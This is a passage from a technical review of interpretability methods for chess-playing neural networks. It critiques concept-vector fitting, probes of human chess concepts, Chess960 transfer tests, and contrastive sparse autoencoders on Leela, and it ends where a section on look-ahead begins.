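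Comparing each line with the root would therefore give the distinction some meaning. The comparison should use only positions with the same player to move as at the root, because the network's input alternates between the two players' perspectives. It should also correct for score drift during a game, perhaps by subtracting the average change over many unrelated lines.

Another option is to forbid negative entries in v. After a ReLU, the lowest possible activation is zero, so it is natural to read a positive activation as the presence of something. Under this rule, negating a solution to one problem no longer solves the other. In the worked example, the difference at depth 3 was (−1, 0, −2), and no vector without negative entries can give it a positive score. The reversed problem has the solution (0, 1, 1), so those lines allow only a prophylactic reading, in which the preferred line has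 less of the second and third activations. The rule is not foolproof, because a positive activation might represent the absence of something.

### A direction for "I am winning"

The most serious objection is that a direction could separate preferred from dispreferred lines by tracking only the expected result, without representing any plan. Preferred lines are those with a high estimated value in the search, and many of the dispreferred lines have values at least 0.20 lower.

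Suppose layer 19 has a direction u along which the score equals White's expected result, from −1 to +1. If the gap in value between the lines also appears in the network's forecasts for the positions along them, then 5u produces a gap of at least 5 × 0.20 = 1 in each comparison. The same vector would work in thousands of unrelated trees. Layer 19 plausibly contains something close to u, because the value head computes its forecast from that layer's activations. Layer 23 belongs to the policy head, which doesn't forecast the result but also gets its input from layer 19.

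How far the objection applies depends on the variant. The network forecasts the result for the player to move, so after a mistake by White at the root, the preferred line has the better forecast at even depths and the worse one at odd depths. A direction that encodes only this forecast therefore fails if the constraints apply at every depth. If they apply at every second depth and the lines have depth 5, the only branch is at the root, and the constraints don't rule this direction out. With depth 10, the branches where Black makes a mistake rule it out. However, a direction that marks the aftermath of a mistake by either player would satisfy the constraints in every variant, and it would have little to do with the particular plan.

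Choosing dispreferred lines by visits alone weakens the link with value. But the direction might then track the network's initial move probabilities, because these partly determine which moves the search tries.

Schut and colleagues can answer this objection with their filtering. They keep a vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn from its prototypes, and they compare this learning with learning from positions sampled at random from AlphaZero's games. If a vector only tracked the expected result, its prototypes would share no plan, and one might expect them to teach little more than random positions do. They also argue that a vector learned from similar plans joins its prototypes through a "unifying plan". The preprint adds a control with random vectors.

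The agreement across positions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction for the expected result would also satisfy the constraints. Such a direction would also easily beat a random vector, which tracks nothing. Learning from prototypes is better evidence, but a vector that tracks value might also explain it. Its prototypes would be positions where the network's forecasts already agree with the search all along the lines. Such positions may be clearer than average and easier to learn from, even if they share no plan.

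A more direct control would take value out of the comparison:

1. Fit a direction u that predicts the network's forecast from the activations at the same layer.
2. From trees outside the fit, collect pairs of lines with nearly equal forecasts at each depth but clearly different visits. Match them as well on the network's initial move probabilities.
3. Check that u prefers the correct line about half the time, as it should on such pairs.
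4. Test the concept direction on them.

If the concept direction also falls to about half, it probably tracked little besides value. If it stays well above half, it contains something more. The teaching test could use the same idea, with prototypes of u instead of random positions as the baseline.

Requiring vᵀu = 0 during the fit would be easier, but it would remove only the part of the forecast that a single direction can capture. It might also remove too much, because a concept that helps a player win ought to be correlated with winning. Schut and colleagues remark in the preprint that strategic concepts may matter more for the value than for the policy. The test is whether a direction adds anything to the forecast, even if the two are correlated.

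### Other ways to use the same contrast

Several standard methods could fit a direction to the same pairs of lines. The table applies four of them to the three differences in the worked example, (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, −2).

| Method | Rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm with a margin | Smallest sum of absolute entries such that every gap is at least 1 | (0.50, 0, −0.75) |
| Linear support vector machine | Smallest sum of squared entries such that every gap is at least 1 | (0.33, −0.33, −0.67) |
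| Logistic regression | Smallest total of log(1 + e^(−gap)) plus half the sum of squared entries | (0.49, −0.23, −0.72) |
| Difference of means | Average of the differences | (1.00, −0.33, −1.00) |

All four vectors separate the three pairs, and they are about 11 to 25 degrees apart. In a real layer, where the data leave thousands of dimensions unconstrained, they could differ much more.

The difference of means needs no optimisation, and one misleading pair shifts it only a little. But it may fail to separate some of the pairs, and it gives weight to activations that differ between the lines for unrelated reasons.

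A support vector machine gives the same direction however we rotate the axes, so it avoids the problem with coordinates, but its vector involves nearly every activation. The usual soft-margin form also penalizes pairs that violate the constraint instead of ruling them out, which makes it less sensitive to a bad label.

Logistic regression needs a penalty on the weights when a vector separates all the pairs, because doubling that vector always reduces the loss and so there is no best solution. As the penalty becomes very small, the fitted direction approaches that of the support vector machine if the penalty is on squared weights, or that of the L1 solution if it is on absolute weights. Once it has a margin, Schut and colleagues' method is therefore a limiting case of sparse logistic regression. It is also close to the linear probes that researchers fit to human labels, and its main novelty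 is the source of its labels.

For the same reason, changing the method would not resolve the value objection. All four methods use the search's preference as the label, and a direction that represents the expected result would help any of them separate the lines.

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues developed for language models in 2022, goes further and uses no labels at all. It takes a question in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and records the model's activations for each. After subtracting the average of each group, so that the word "yes" or "no" doesn't give the answer away, it looks for a direction that turns the activations into probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises

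(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is true. The second excludes the trivial solution in which both are 0.5.

This loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping two probabilities that add up to 1 leaves the loss unchanged. In chess, the search's labels consistently identify the preferred line, though they don't determine whether the direction represents active or prophylactic play. The condition that exactly one of the pair is true also has no equivalent in chess, where both lines may increase a player's space, or neither may. Without the search's labels, any feature that reliably differs between two lines could satisfy the loss, including whether one side has castled.

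### Plans with several concepts, and concepts that are not linear

It is hard to isolate a single concept when a plan serves several. Suppose one activation measures space, another measures king safety, and the preferred line is ahead by 1 on both, so δ = (1, 1). The constraint is v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. Space alone, (1, 0), king safety alone, (0, 1), and an even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), all satisfy it with a norm of 1, so the fit has no basis for choosing among them. More pairs of the same kind don't help. Adding a pair in which only space changes, δ = (1, 0), requires v₁ ≥ 1 and makes (1, 0) the only solution.

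*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. When the two samples in a pair differ in several concepts, a method may recover only mixtures of those concepts, and steering with one of the resulting vectors can change all of those concepts at once. Separating them requires, for each concept, pairs that differ only in that concept. A chess search rarely provides such pairs, because one move can open a file, weaken a pawn and free a bishop at the same time. Using many dispreferred lines might help if they lack different parts of the plan.

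The fit can also fail when a concept is not linear in the activations. Suppose an activation measures how far a pawn has advanced, and the best place for it is the fourth rank. In one tree, the preferred line puts the pawn on the fourth rank and the dispreferred line leaves it on the third, so δ = 1. In another, the preferred line again puts it on the fourth but the dispreferred line advances it to the fifth, so δ = −1. No weight on this activation satisfies both constraints, although the plan is the same in both trees. A later layer might compute the distance from the ideal rank, which a direction in that layer could use.

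If the layer contains no such activation, the fit can still nearly always satisfy both constraints by using activations unrelated to the pawn, because the layer has thousands of others. The resulting sparse vector would separate every fitted pair but represent something else.

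## Tests on positions the fit has not seen

A fit with thousands of activations to choose from can match almost any labels, so the main test of a direction is whether it still works on new positions. Researchers were already testing this in chess programs, with concepts that players had names for, before anyone took labels from the search.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, who first posted their results in November 2021, investigated whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts despite never seeing a human game. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function adds up hand-written terms such as material, king safety and space. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether the player to move has a pawn pinned to the king.

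They drew positions from 100,000 human games and tested each probe on 30,000 positions held out of its training. For yes-or-no concepts they measured accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. For numerical concepts they used r², the share of the variation that the probe explains. They removed duplicates but split the data by position, not by game, so a test position may closely resemble training positions from the same game.

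McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. Many concepts were hard to predict for roughly the first 32,000 steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by about layer 10. As a control, they trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero on the test positions everywhere.

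Some concepts became harder to predict later in training or in later layers. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder. Its score for imbalance, which rates combinations of pieces, was predictable from early layers but not from the last shared layer. Consistent with this, imbalance got almost no weight when six Stockfish terms were used to predict AlphaZero's value output. Among the other terms, material and space mattered first, after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000.

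Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between the saved versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it handled material better, and that the improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was mostly in king safety. His judgement agrees with the probe results only on timing, but it didn't depend on them.

A probe's errors can also come from the labels. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search will find them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take some account of them. The probe's output therefore differed from Stockfish's score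 partly because the network had information that the formula lacked.

Other researchers have used similar methods on other programs. McGrath and colleagues mention work on an agent that plays Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, and on Go programs, using concepts taken from written commentary. Schut and colleagues say that researchers also found human-like concepts in the neural network that recent versions of Stockfish use.

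McGrath and colleagues concluded from the levelling off that their concepts described only the earlier layers, and that discovering concepts in the later layers would need new methods. Several of these researchers then worked on the method that takes its labels from the search.

### Held-out tests of the new method

Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested their method on four sets of known ones. They fitted directions to part of the labelled data, then measured how many of the constraints held in the rest. The ranges below cover layers 19, 20, 21 and 23.

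| Labels | Share of held-out constraints satisfied | Rough equivalent in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.95–0.99 | 88–95% |
| Stockfish's evaluation terms | 0.73–0.77 | 67–70% |
| Strategic puzzles | 0.90–0.92 | 82–84% |
| Openings | 0.99–1.00 | 95–100% |

The last column is a conversion, not a reported result. Satisfying a constraint requires ranking two positions by how much of the concept each has, which is easier than deciding whether a single position has it. If the scores of positions with and without the concept follow two bell curves of equal width, a direction that orders 95% of pairs correctly can, with the best cut-off, classify only about 88% of single positions correctly.

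A random vector would satisfy half the constraints on average, because v and −v order every pair in opposite ways. Schut and colleagues report no random-vector baseline for this test, and 0.5 may be too low a baseline. Positions with queens still on the board mostly come from earlier in the game, so they differ from positions without queens in many other respects. A random vector that correlated with the number of pieces left would satisfy well over half the constraints. A stricter baseline would be the test scores of many random vectors, each with its sign chosen to fit the training positions.

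Even so, no baseline of this kind is likely to reach 0.99. The high figures show that the method can find directions that generalise, but they are weaker evidence of how well it finds advanced ideas. AlphaZero's input has a separate entry for each type of piece on each square, so adding up the entries for White's queen separates every position with a white queen from every position without one. An opening can also largely be recognised from where the pawns and pieces stand. For these two sets, the main finding is that a weighted sum can still recover the information from the late layers. This is more surprising at layer 20, where the network has reduced the position to 64 numbers.

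The Stockfish terms are a harder test, since many depend on how pieces interact, and the results are much weaker. McGrath and colleagues' work suggests this is partly because Schut and colleagues tested only the last shared layer and later layers, where some of Stockfish's terms are already hard to predict. A strong network may not need Stockfish's exact formula for threats, even if it evaluates threats very well.

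### The rows at zero

Some individual Stockfish concepts have a score of exactly 0.0. This is much worse than chance. If the direction had merely failed to learn anything, its score should be somewhere near 0.5, and if it really ordered every pair the wrong way round, flipping its sign would give a perfect score. There are several more likely explanations:

- **Too few positions.** Suppose only one test position has the concept and nine do not. Even a meaningless direction has a one in ten chance of ranking the single position last, which gives a score of 0.0.
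- **An empty solution.** The solver may have returned the zero vector, which satisfies no constraint if the evaluation program requires one score to be strictly higher.
- **Labels that never vary.** Six of the endgame rows, for queens and for space, have identical scores, which would be a strange coincidence if each had its own informative labels. Stockfish gives most terms separate values for the middlegame and the endgame, and version 8 appears to set the endgame value of both these terms to zero in every position. There would then be nothing to learn.

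If the third explanation is right, those rows should be excluded from the average. Removing rows at 0.0 would raise it. For example, if one concept in ten scored 0.0 and the others averaged 0.84, the overall average would be about 0.76. So the range of 0.73 to 0.77 probably combines directions that work fairly well with others that were never properly fitted.

Small differences between layers are not worth interpreting, because the preprint reports its methods and results inconsistently. It gives the split between training and test data as 80/20 in one place and 90/10 in another, and its detailed results for pieces and strategic puzzles average higher than its summary figures.

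### How few examples are enough

Schut and colleagues also varied the number of training examples and found that about ten were enough for concepts about pieces. Sparsity makes it possible to find a direction among 16,384 activations with so few examples.

Suppose we have ten positions with a white queen and ten without, and we look for a single activation that is higher in all of the first group than in any of the second. An irrelevant activation would rank the 20 positions in random order. There are 184,756 possible sets of top ten positions, and only one contains all ten positions with a white queen. Among 16,384 irrelevant activations, we would expect about 0.09 to pass by luck. An activation that passes is therefore probably relevant, though it may track something correlated with having a white queen.

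This efficiency doesn't carry over to a vector fitted to a single search tree. With lines of depth 5 there are only five comparisons, and an irrelevant activation has a 1 in 32 chance of being higher on the preferred line in all of them. It has the same chance of being lower in all of them, which works just as well because its weight can be negative. About 1,000 of the 16,384 activations would pass by luck if the comparisons were independent. (Many activations are zero after a ReLU, which reduces the number, but positions along a line resemble one another, which raises it.)

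The difference is that ten queen positions from ten games have little in common apart from the queen, while five positions from one line share almost everything.

### Chess without opening theory

A test position can be new but still resemble the positions used in the fit. For a harder test, Lomasov and colleagues fitted directions to standard chess and applied them to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The rules and general strategy stay much the same, but memorised openings become useless.

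The model in this study is a transformer with 270 million parameters that picks its moves without search. It therefore produces no preferred and dispreferred lines to compare, and all the concepts are static and labelled by people. The network has 18 layers and represents a position and a move as 79 tokens, with 1,024 activations each. It plays standard chess at an Elo rating of about 2750, but Chess960 at a level closer to an amateur's.

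The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. Lomasov and colleagues used six themes: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, kingside pawn advances, and queenside pawn advances. For Chess960 they built their own set of 240 positions, 40 for each theme, with labels from players rated above 2200.

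They compared three kinds of probe. The first is a sparse concept vector adapted from Schut and colleagues, which they fitted by minimising

λ‖v‖₁ + average of max(0, vᵀz⁻ − vᵀz⁺)

over pairs of positions with and without the concept. This penalises a wrongly ordered pair instead of forbidding it. But like the original formula, it has the zero vector as its best solution. The reported results are well above chance, so the training presumably stopped before it got there. A vector that has shrunk can still order positions correctly, because only its direction matters.

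The second probe is logistic regression on the same 1,024 activations, taken from the token that the network uses to rate the move. The third is a small neural network that takes all 79 tokens as input. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six themes.

| Probe | Standard only | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Both kinds together | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
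| Sparse concept vector | 82.1 | 73.9 | 82.8 | 72.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 65.3 |
| Neural probe | 62.5 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 59.5 |

Each probe scores 7 or 8 percentage points lower on average on Chess960 positions. Only four of the 18 comparisons show a drop of more than 10 points, and none shows more than 12, although Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%. Scores for knight outposts fall most, by 9 to 12 points depending on the probe, while those for control of the centre fall by only 1 to 5.

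Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The last column makes this explanation hard to confirm. If directions from standard chess did badly because they depend on familiar patterns, directions trained on Chess960 should do better there, but two of the three probes do worse. Perhaps the network represents these positions poorly, which would fit its weak play in Chess960 and partly support their interpretation. Or the training set may be too small, since five-fold cross-validation leaves about 32 positive examples per theme. Training on equally small samples of standard positions would help to separate these explanations.

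The ranking of the probes is also uncertain. Lomasov and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5 to classify single positions with the second and third probes, but they give no cut-off for the concept vector. If the concept vector's accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order, its task was easier than classifying single positions. By the same bell-curve conversion as before, logistic regression's 76.5% would correspond to about 85% of pairs, slightly above the concept vector's 82.1%.

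The neural probe's low scores are probably due to a training problem. It could nearly reproduce logistic regression by ignoring every token but one, so it has the information it needs. The concept vector is still the most accurate of the three probes on Chess960, but only because its accuracy was higher to begin with. It loses slightly more accuracy there than the other two, which does not support Lomasov and colleagues' suggestion that sparse representations transfer better than distributed ones.

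They also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 and found that accuracy falls with depth. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". One concept vector for pawn play in the centre, trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960, fell from 75% accuracy at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

That seems too strong. Schut and colleagues used strategic puzzles from the same test suite, and their directions satisfied 90–92% of held-out constraints in AlphaZero's final layers. The two networks differ in design and training, and a layer of AlphaZero's main stack has 16 times as many activations as the single token in the transformer. The fall may therefore be specific to this network, or to the one token used for two of the probes. This possibility is some reason to test several layers before concluding that a network lacks a concept.

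### Directions without labels

All of these tests rely on human-labelled concepts. The preprint does not report the share of held-out constraints satisfied for the concepts that Schut and colleagues discovered without labels. The success on pieces and openings shows that the optimisation can recover a direction when the labels are good, but not whether the search's preferences are good labels.

Finding prototypes for a vector doesn't settle this, because Schut and colleagues choose positions that satisfy the vector's constraints as prototypes, and even a meaningless vector would have some. If the lines have depth 5 and the comparisons are independent, all five constraints would hold by chance in 1 of every 32 positions, or about 124 of the 3,974 positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. If the constraints apply only at every second depth, they would all hold in a quarter of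 those positions, or nearly 1,000.

The best held-out evidence comes from teaching experiments. Schut and colleagues randomly split each concept's prototypes into two parts, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on one part, and checked how often it chose the full-strength network's move in the other. This uses new positions, but it tests the set of prototypes directly and the concept direction only indirectly. The positions used for fitting average about three per game. If the prototypes have a similar source, a random split could put positions from the same game in both parts, and the earlier version might do well on a test position because it resembles one from training. Splitting by game would remove this problem.

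Directions fitted to search trees are harder to test directly than directions for labelled concepts, because there are no correct answers to check them against. A queen direction is wrong if it gives a low score to a position with a queen. But when a direction fitted to one search tree fails in another, the direction may be bad, or the second position may call for a different plan.

One could still compare success rates by fitting two vectors to each search tree, one to the search's actual preferences and one to the same lines with the preferences swapped at random. The success rate is how often a vector satisfies the constraints in trees from other games. If the vectors fitted to the actual preferences succeed clearly more often, the search's preferences have something in common across positions, although a direction for the expected result could produce the same pattern.

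## Learning many features at once from pairs of lines

A vector fitted to one search tree may describe only that tree. The contrastive sparse autoencoder that Poupart developed for Leela in 2024 learns about two thousand features at once, from pairs of lines that start from 200,000 positions. Training keeps a feature only if it is useful in many positions, so a coincidence in one tree should not produce a feature. But the features separate preferred from dispreferred lines only slightly better than chance, and some still respond to a single line.

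### An ordinary sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature with its own direction, and nobody has to label the features in advance. The simplest version has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e z + b_e)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns the activations z into a list f of feature activations, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by its vector, which is a column of W_d, and adds up the results to get ẑ, an approximation of z. Training minimises

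‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises a poor approximation, the second penalises using many features or large activations, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can represent z = (2, 2) as 2 of the first vector plus 2 of the second, for a total activation of 4, or as about 2.8 of the third alone. The penalty is smaller with the third vector. When two activations often rise together, the SAE therefore tends to learn a separate feature for the combination, so a dictionary can usefully hold more features than the layer has activations.

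Making a feature's activation ten times smaller and its vector ten times longer lowers the penalty without changing the approximation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which trained SAEs on networks that play chess and Othello, prevents this by fixing the length of every vector at 1. Poupart instead multiplies each activation by the length of its vector when computing the penalty.

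This loss trains an SAE to learn the features that most help reconstruct the activations, whether or not they relate to plans. In a chess network, those features may mostly describe where the pieces stand.

### Adding a second position

Poupart joins the activations of the root position, s₀, to those of a later position on a line:

z⁺ = [z(s₀); z(sₜ⁺)] for the preferred line

z⁻ = [z(s₀); z(sₜ⁻)] for the dispreferred line

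The SAE processes one board square at a time. Its input has 256 numbers, apparently 128 for that square in each of the two positions, and its dictionary has 2,048 features. The single-direction fit can tie a concept to particular squares. The SAE avoids this by using the same dictionary on every square.

Poupart then divides the features into a common set c, meant to describe what both lines inherit from the root, and a differentiating set d, meant to describe what sets them apart. A contrastive loss encourages this division:

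‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero when the common features have the same activations for both lines, and the second is zero when no differentiating feature is active on both. A further term requires the common features to reconstruct the root without help from d. Finally, a linear classifier P uses the d-features to estimate the probability that an input comes from the preferred line, with the loss

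−log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻))

Here is an invented example with four features.

| Feature | Preferred line | Dispreferred line | Contrastive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁, locked pawns in the centre | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| c₂, castled king | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| d₁, rook on an open file | 3 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| d₂, weak pawn | 0 | 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

The total is 3.5, and most of it comes from d₁, even though d₁ is three times as active on the preferred line. d₁ would satisfy a contrast constraint, since 3 is more than 1. If d₁ had an activation of 1 on both lines, it wouldn't distinguish them, yet its penalty would fall to 1. The loss therefore favours ideas that are present on one line and absent from the other, and it may work against ideas that come in degrees.

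Swapping the two lines in the table leaves the total at 3.5, so the contrastive loss doesn't depend on which line the agent prefers. Only the classifier uses that information. Suppose it gives d₁ a weight of +1 and d₂ a weight of −1. The preferred line then scores 3, which the classifier converts to a probability of 0.95, and the dispreferred line scores −1, which it converts to 0.27. The classifier's loss is 0.36 with the correct labels and 4.36 with the labels swapped.

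Another difficulty is that the encoder processes each line without seeing the other. If most sensible lines from a position put a rook on an open file, d₁ incurs a penalty on most pairs, and training pushes the encoder to use it less, even where only the preferred line has the rook there. The c-features have the opposite problem, because they can reliably match across the two lines only if they ignore everything after the root or are never active.

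The contrastive loss has the same loophole as the uncorrected sparsity penalty. Shrinking every feature's activation tenfold and lengthening its vector to match would leave the reconstruction and Poupart's corrected sparsity penalty unchanged, but it would cut the first contrastive term by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Training evidently didn't shrink the activations much in this way, because the contrastive loss ended at 10.7, compared with a total feature activation of about 27 per input. A loss that high also means the division into common and differentiating features is far from complete.

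### How well the features separate the lines

Poupart took positions from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a tournament for chess programs, leaving out the first moves of each game. He set aside 20,000 positions for testing. He doesn't say in the paper which layer he used, but file names in lczero-planning's *activations*, the dataset released with the project, suggest he used layer 9 of a ten-layer Leela network with an Elo rating of 4238 on the project's own scale.

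The SAE explains 81% of the variance in the activations on held-out data, with about 73 active features per input. It does equally well on the training data, so the dictionary generalises as a compressed description of the network's activations. Poupart separately tested whether the dictionary captures what makes a line good by training linear classifiers on the finished features.

| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy if classes are balanced |
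|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (c) | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 54% |
| Differentiating (d) | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 57% |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 58% |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "preferred" labels that are correct, recall is the share of preferred inputs that it finds, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. Poupart does not state what share of the inputs come from preferred lines, so the chance level is uncertain. If half do, as the paired design suggests, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5, and answering "preferred" every time gives 0.67, which is higher than any score in the table. The last column therefore converts the results to accuracy. Reviewers for a 2024 workshop called these scores "barely above threshold levels" in criticisms that Poupart published on his website.

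According to the paper's text, the classifier does better with the c-features than with the d-features, but the paper's table shows the reverse. The table's order is expected, since training rewarded the d-features for separating the lines and penalised the c-features for differing between them. The small size of the gap needs explaining, because if the c-features really were the same on both lines, no classifier could use them to beat chance.

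These low scores may mean that a line's merit is not linearly readable from this layer, but three aspects of the experiment would produce low scores even if it were.

The preferred and dispreferred labels are weak. Poupart chose the lines without tree search. He tested several ways of picking moves from the network's raw outputs and found that using the move probabilities alone led to better play than almost any combination that included the predicted result. He therefore built the lines from those probabilities, sampling the dispreferred ones after removing the top move. Schut and colleagues required a gap in value or visits, but Poupart did not. If the network gives two moves probabilities of 41% and 40%, the "dispreferred" line may be just as good. The two sides' mistakes may also cancel out if both keep avoiding their top moves.

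The classifier also receives only one square at a time. An empty corner of the board may look nearly identical on both lines, although the network can store information about the whole position there.

The third problem is that the point of view alternates with depth, so a single classifier used at all depths can't follow White's advantage with one set of weights. Poupart reports a related "blinking problem", in which a feature behaves differently for White and Black, and suggests pairing only positions with the same player to move.

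Training the same classifier on the raw activations would be a useful check. If it did much better, the relevant information would be in the 19% of variance that the dictionary leaves out. If it did equally badly, the labels, the single squares or the layer would be more likely causes.

The current results give little support to the idea that one linear readout, shared by all positions, can separate good lines from bad ones. The single-direction method assumes less because it fits a new direction in each tree, but that fit is too flexible to show that a line's merit is linearly readable.

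### What the features respond to

To interpret a feature, Poupart looked at the inputs that activate it most and drew its activation on every square of those boards. He presents two features in detail and says he cherry-picked them. The first seems to concern protection. In one position, it is active on the king, on a traditional safe square for the king and on the path between them. In another, Black's king is in serious danger, and a safe move might be to bring the queen back. The second feature seems to concern rook threats. It is active for both colours, in one position where a black rook should give check and in another where a white rook should capture a knight.

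These descriptions are plausible, but each is based on two boards chosen from the 16 that activated the feature most. Those boards don't show how the feature behaves at ordinary activation levels, or how often it is active without any threat or danger. They also don't show that the feature occurs more often on preferred lines, the evidence that would connect it to a plan.

Other features are clearly not chess concepts. One is active mostly on the corner square a1. Another is active on almost every square of one board and inactive on the comparison board. Poupart describes such features as look-up tables for particular lines. They can reduce the training loss by memorising those lines, so they fail in the same way as a direction that fits only one tree.

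The activation frequencies suggest further problems. Of the c-features, 153 are nearly dead, meaning they are active on less than 0.1% of inputs, but no d-features are. Another 177 features, 119 of them in d, are active on more than 10% of inputs, which is often too broad for a specific idea. The c-features also concentrate on fewer lines than the d-features do. Dead c-features are unsurprising, since a feature that is always zero never differs between two lines. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a related split to language models. It encourages high-level features to be similar for neighbouring words, but guards against a similar collapse by penalising them for being similar across unrelated texts.

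The workshop reviewers also objected that the paper didn't compare the method with an ordinary SAE. Poupart's poster for the workshop adds this comparison, using puzzles from the chess website Lichess. He replaced the network's activations with the SAE's approximation, removed one feature at a time, and measured how much worse the network predicted the moves. Removing contrastive features hurt the predictions more than removing ordinary features did, but hurt the reconstruction less. This is the best evidence that the contrastive losses change what the dictionary learns, because it measures an effect on the network's output. It shows that the features matter for choosing moves in tactical puzzles, though a feature could affect those choices without representing a plan. The poster lists shallow interpretation of the features as one of its limitations.

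### One direction per tree or one dictionary for all

A shared dictionary can represent several concepts in a plan as separate features, whereas a single direction may mix them. Researchers can also count how often each feature occurs and look for it in new games without refitting.

But a dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations. An idea that matters in one position out of 100,000 barely affects the average loss, so training does little to make the SAE learn a feature for it, even if the idea decides the game. Schut and colleagues were looking for unusual ideas, and a direction fitted to one tree can at least respond to a plan that appears nowhere else. The dictionary also doesn't show which of its 2,048 features explain a given preference.

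For some networks, a dictionary may add little to the raw activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained SAEs on the activations at single squares in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The SAE features for the agent's next actions had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than those of the network's own channels. The layer studied has only 32 channels per square, so the result may not carry over to Leela, but raw channels are an easy baseline to compute.

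### Later dictionaries and later pairs

More recent dictionaries for chess networks seem to be trained without paired lines and checked more carefully. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at different skill levels. Because a good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary captures chess, the paper also measures how well the best single feature detects each of 93 labelled concepts. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a transcoder on the later network Maia-3. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. The order of its 8,192 features is arbitrary, so the paper annotates the first 20 from each layer to get a nearly unbiased sample instead of hand-picked examples. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites Poupart but uses a different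 method, building sparse replacements for Leela's layers.

Researchers have since trained paired dictionaries on language models, for which they have many pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fed joined pairs of activations to a single encoder, much as Poupart did, though the two activations in each pair came from different layers or training stages. Two of the training methods it tried produced no features exclusive to one member of the pair. Joining the inputs is therefore not enough to separate shared features from exclusive ones, which supports Poupart's decision to add explicit losses for this.

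Two other designs avoid the split between c and d. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) trains one of its SAEs directly on the difference between two answers' representations. In chess, this would mean training on δ, the difference between the two lines at the same depth. Subtraction removes whatever the lines share, so a feature could represent a change in degree, such as the rook activity in the four-feature example, without being penalized for appearing on both lines.

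*SparseRM* (2025) starts from a trained SAE, ranks its features by how well they separate preferred from dispreferred answers, and trains a small network on the top-ranked ones. A chess version could learn its dictionary from millions of ordinary positions and use the search's preferences only to select features. This would need far fewer searched positions than training a dictionary on pairs, but it could only find ideas already in the dictionary.

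## How the network itself represents future moves

The methods above fit directions that separate good lines of play from bad ones. But if the network works out future moves during a single forward pass, those moves are also in its activations, and a fitted direction could capture them instead of the idea behind the plan. The main evidence that a chess network looks ahead in this way comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied a Leela transformer with the tree search switched off.

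In one example from Jenner and colleagues, White checks with a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with the h-pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. Leela's network scores a move using only the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. They guessed that earlier layers store future moves in a similar way, which would make h4 important before White has moved the knight.

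### Choosing the puzzles

The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. A network can solve many such puzzles by recognising familiar patterns, so a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million, was used to remove the easy ones. A puzzle was kept only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the reply is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

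Most of these puzzles involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and their selection can't measure how often it does so in quieter ones.

### Patching one square at a time

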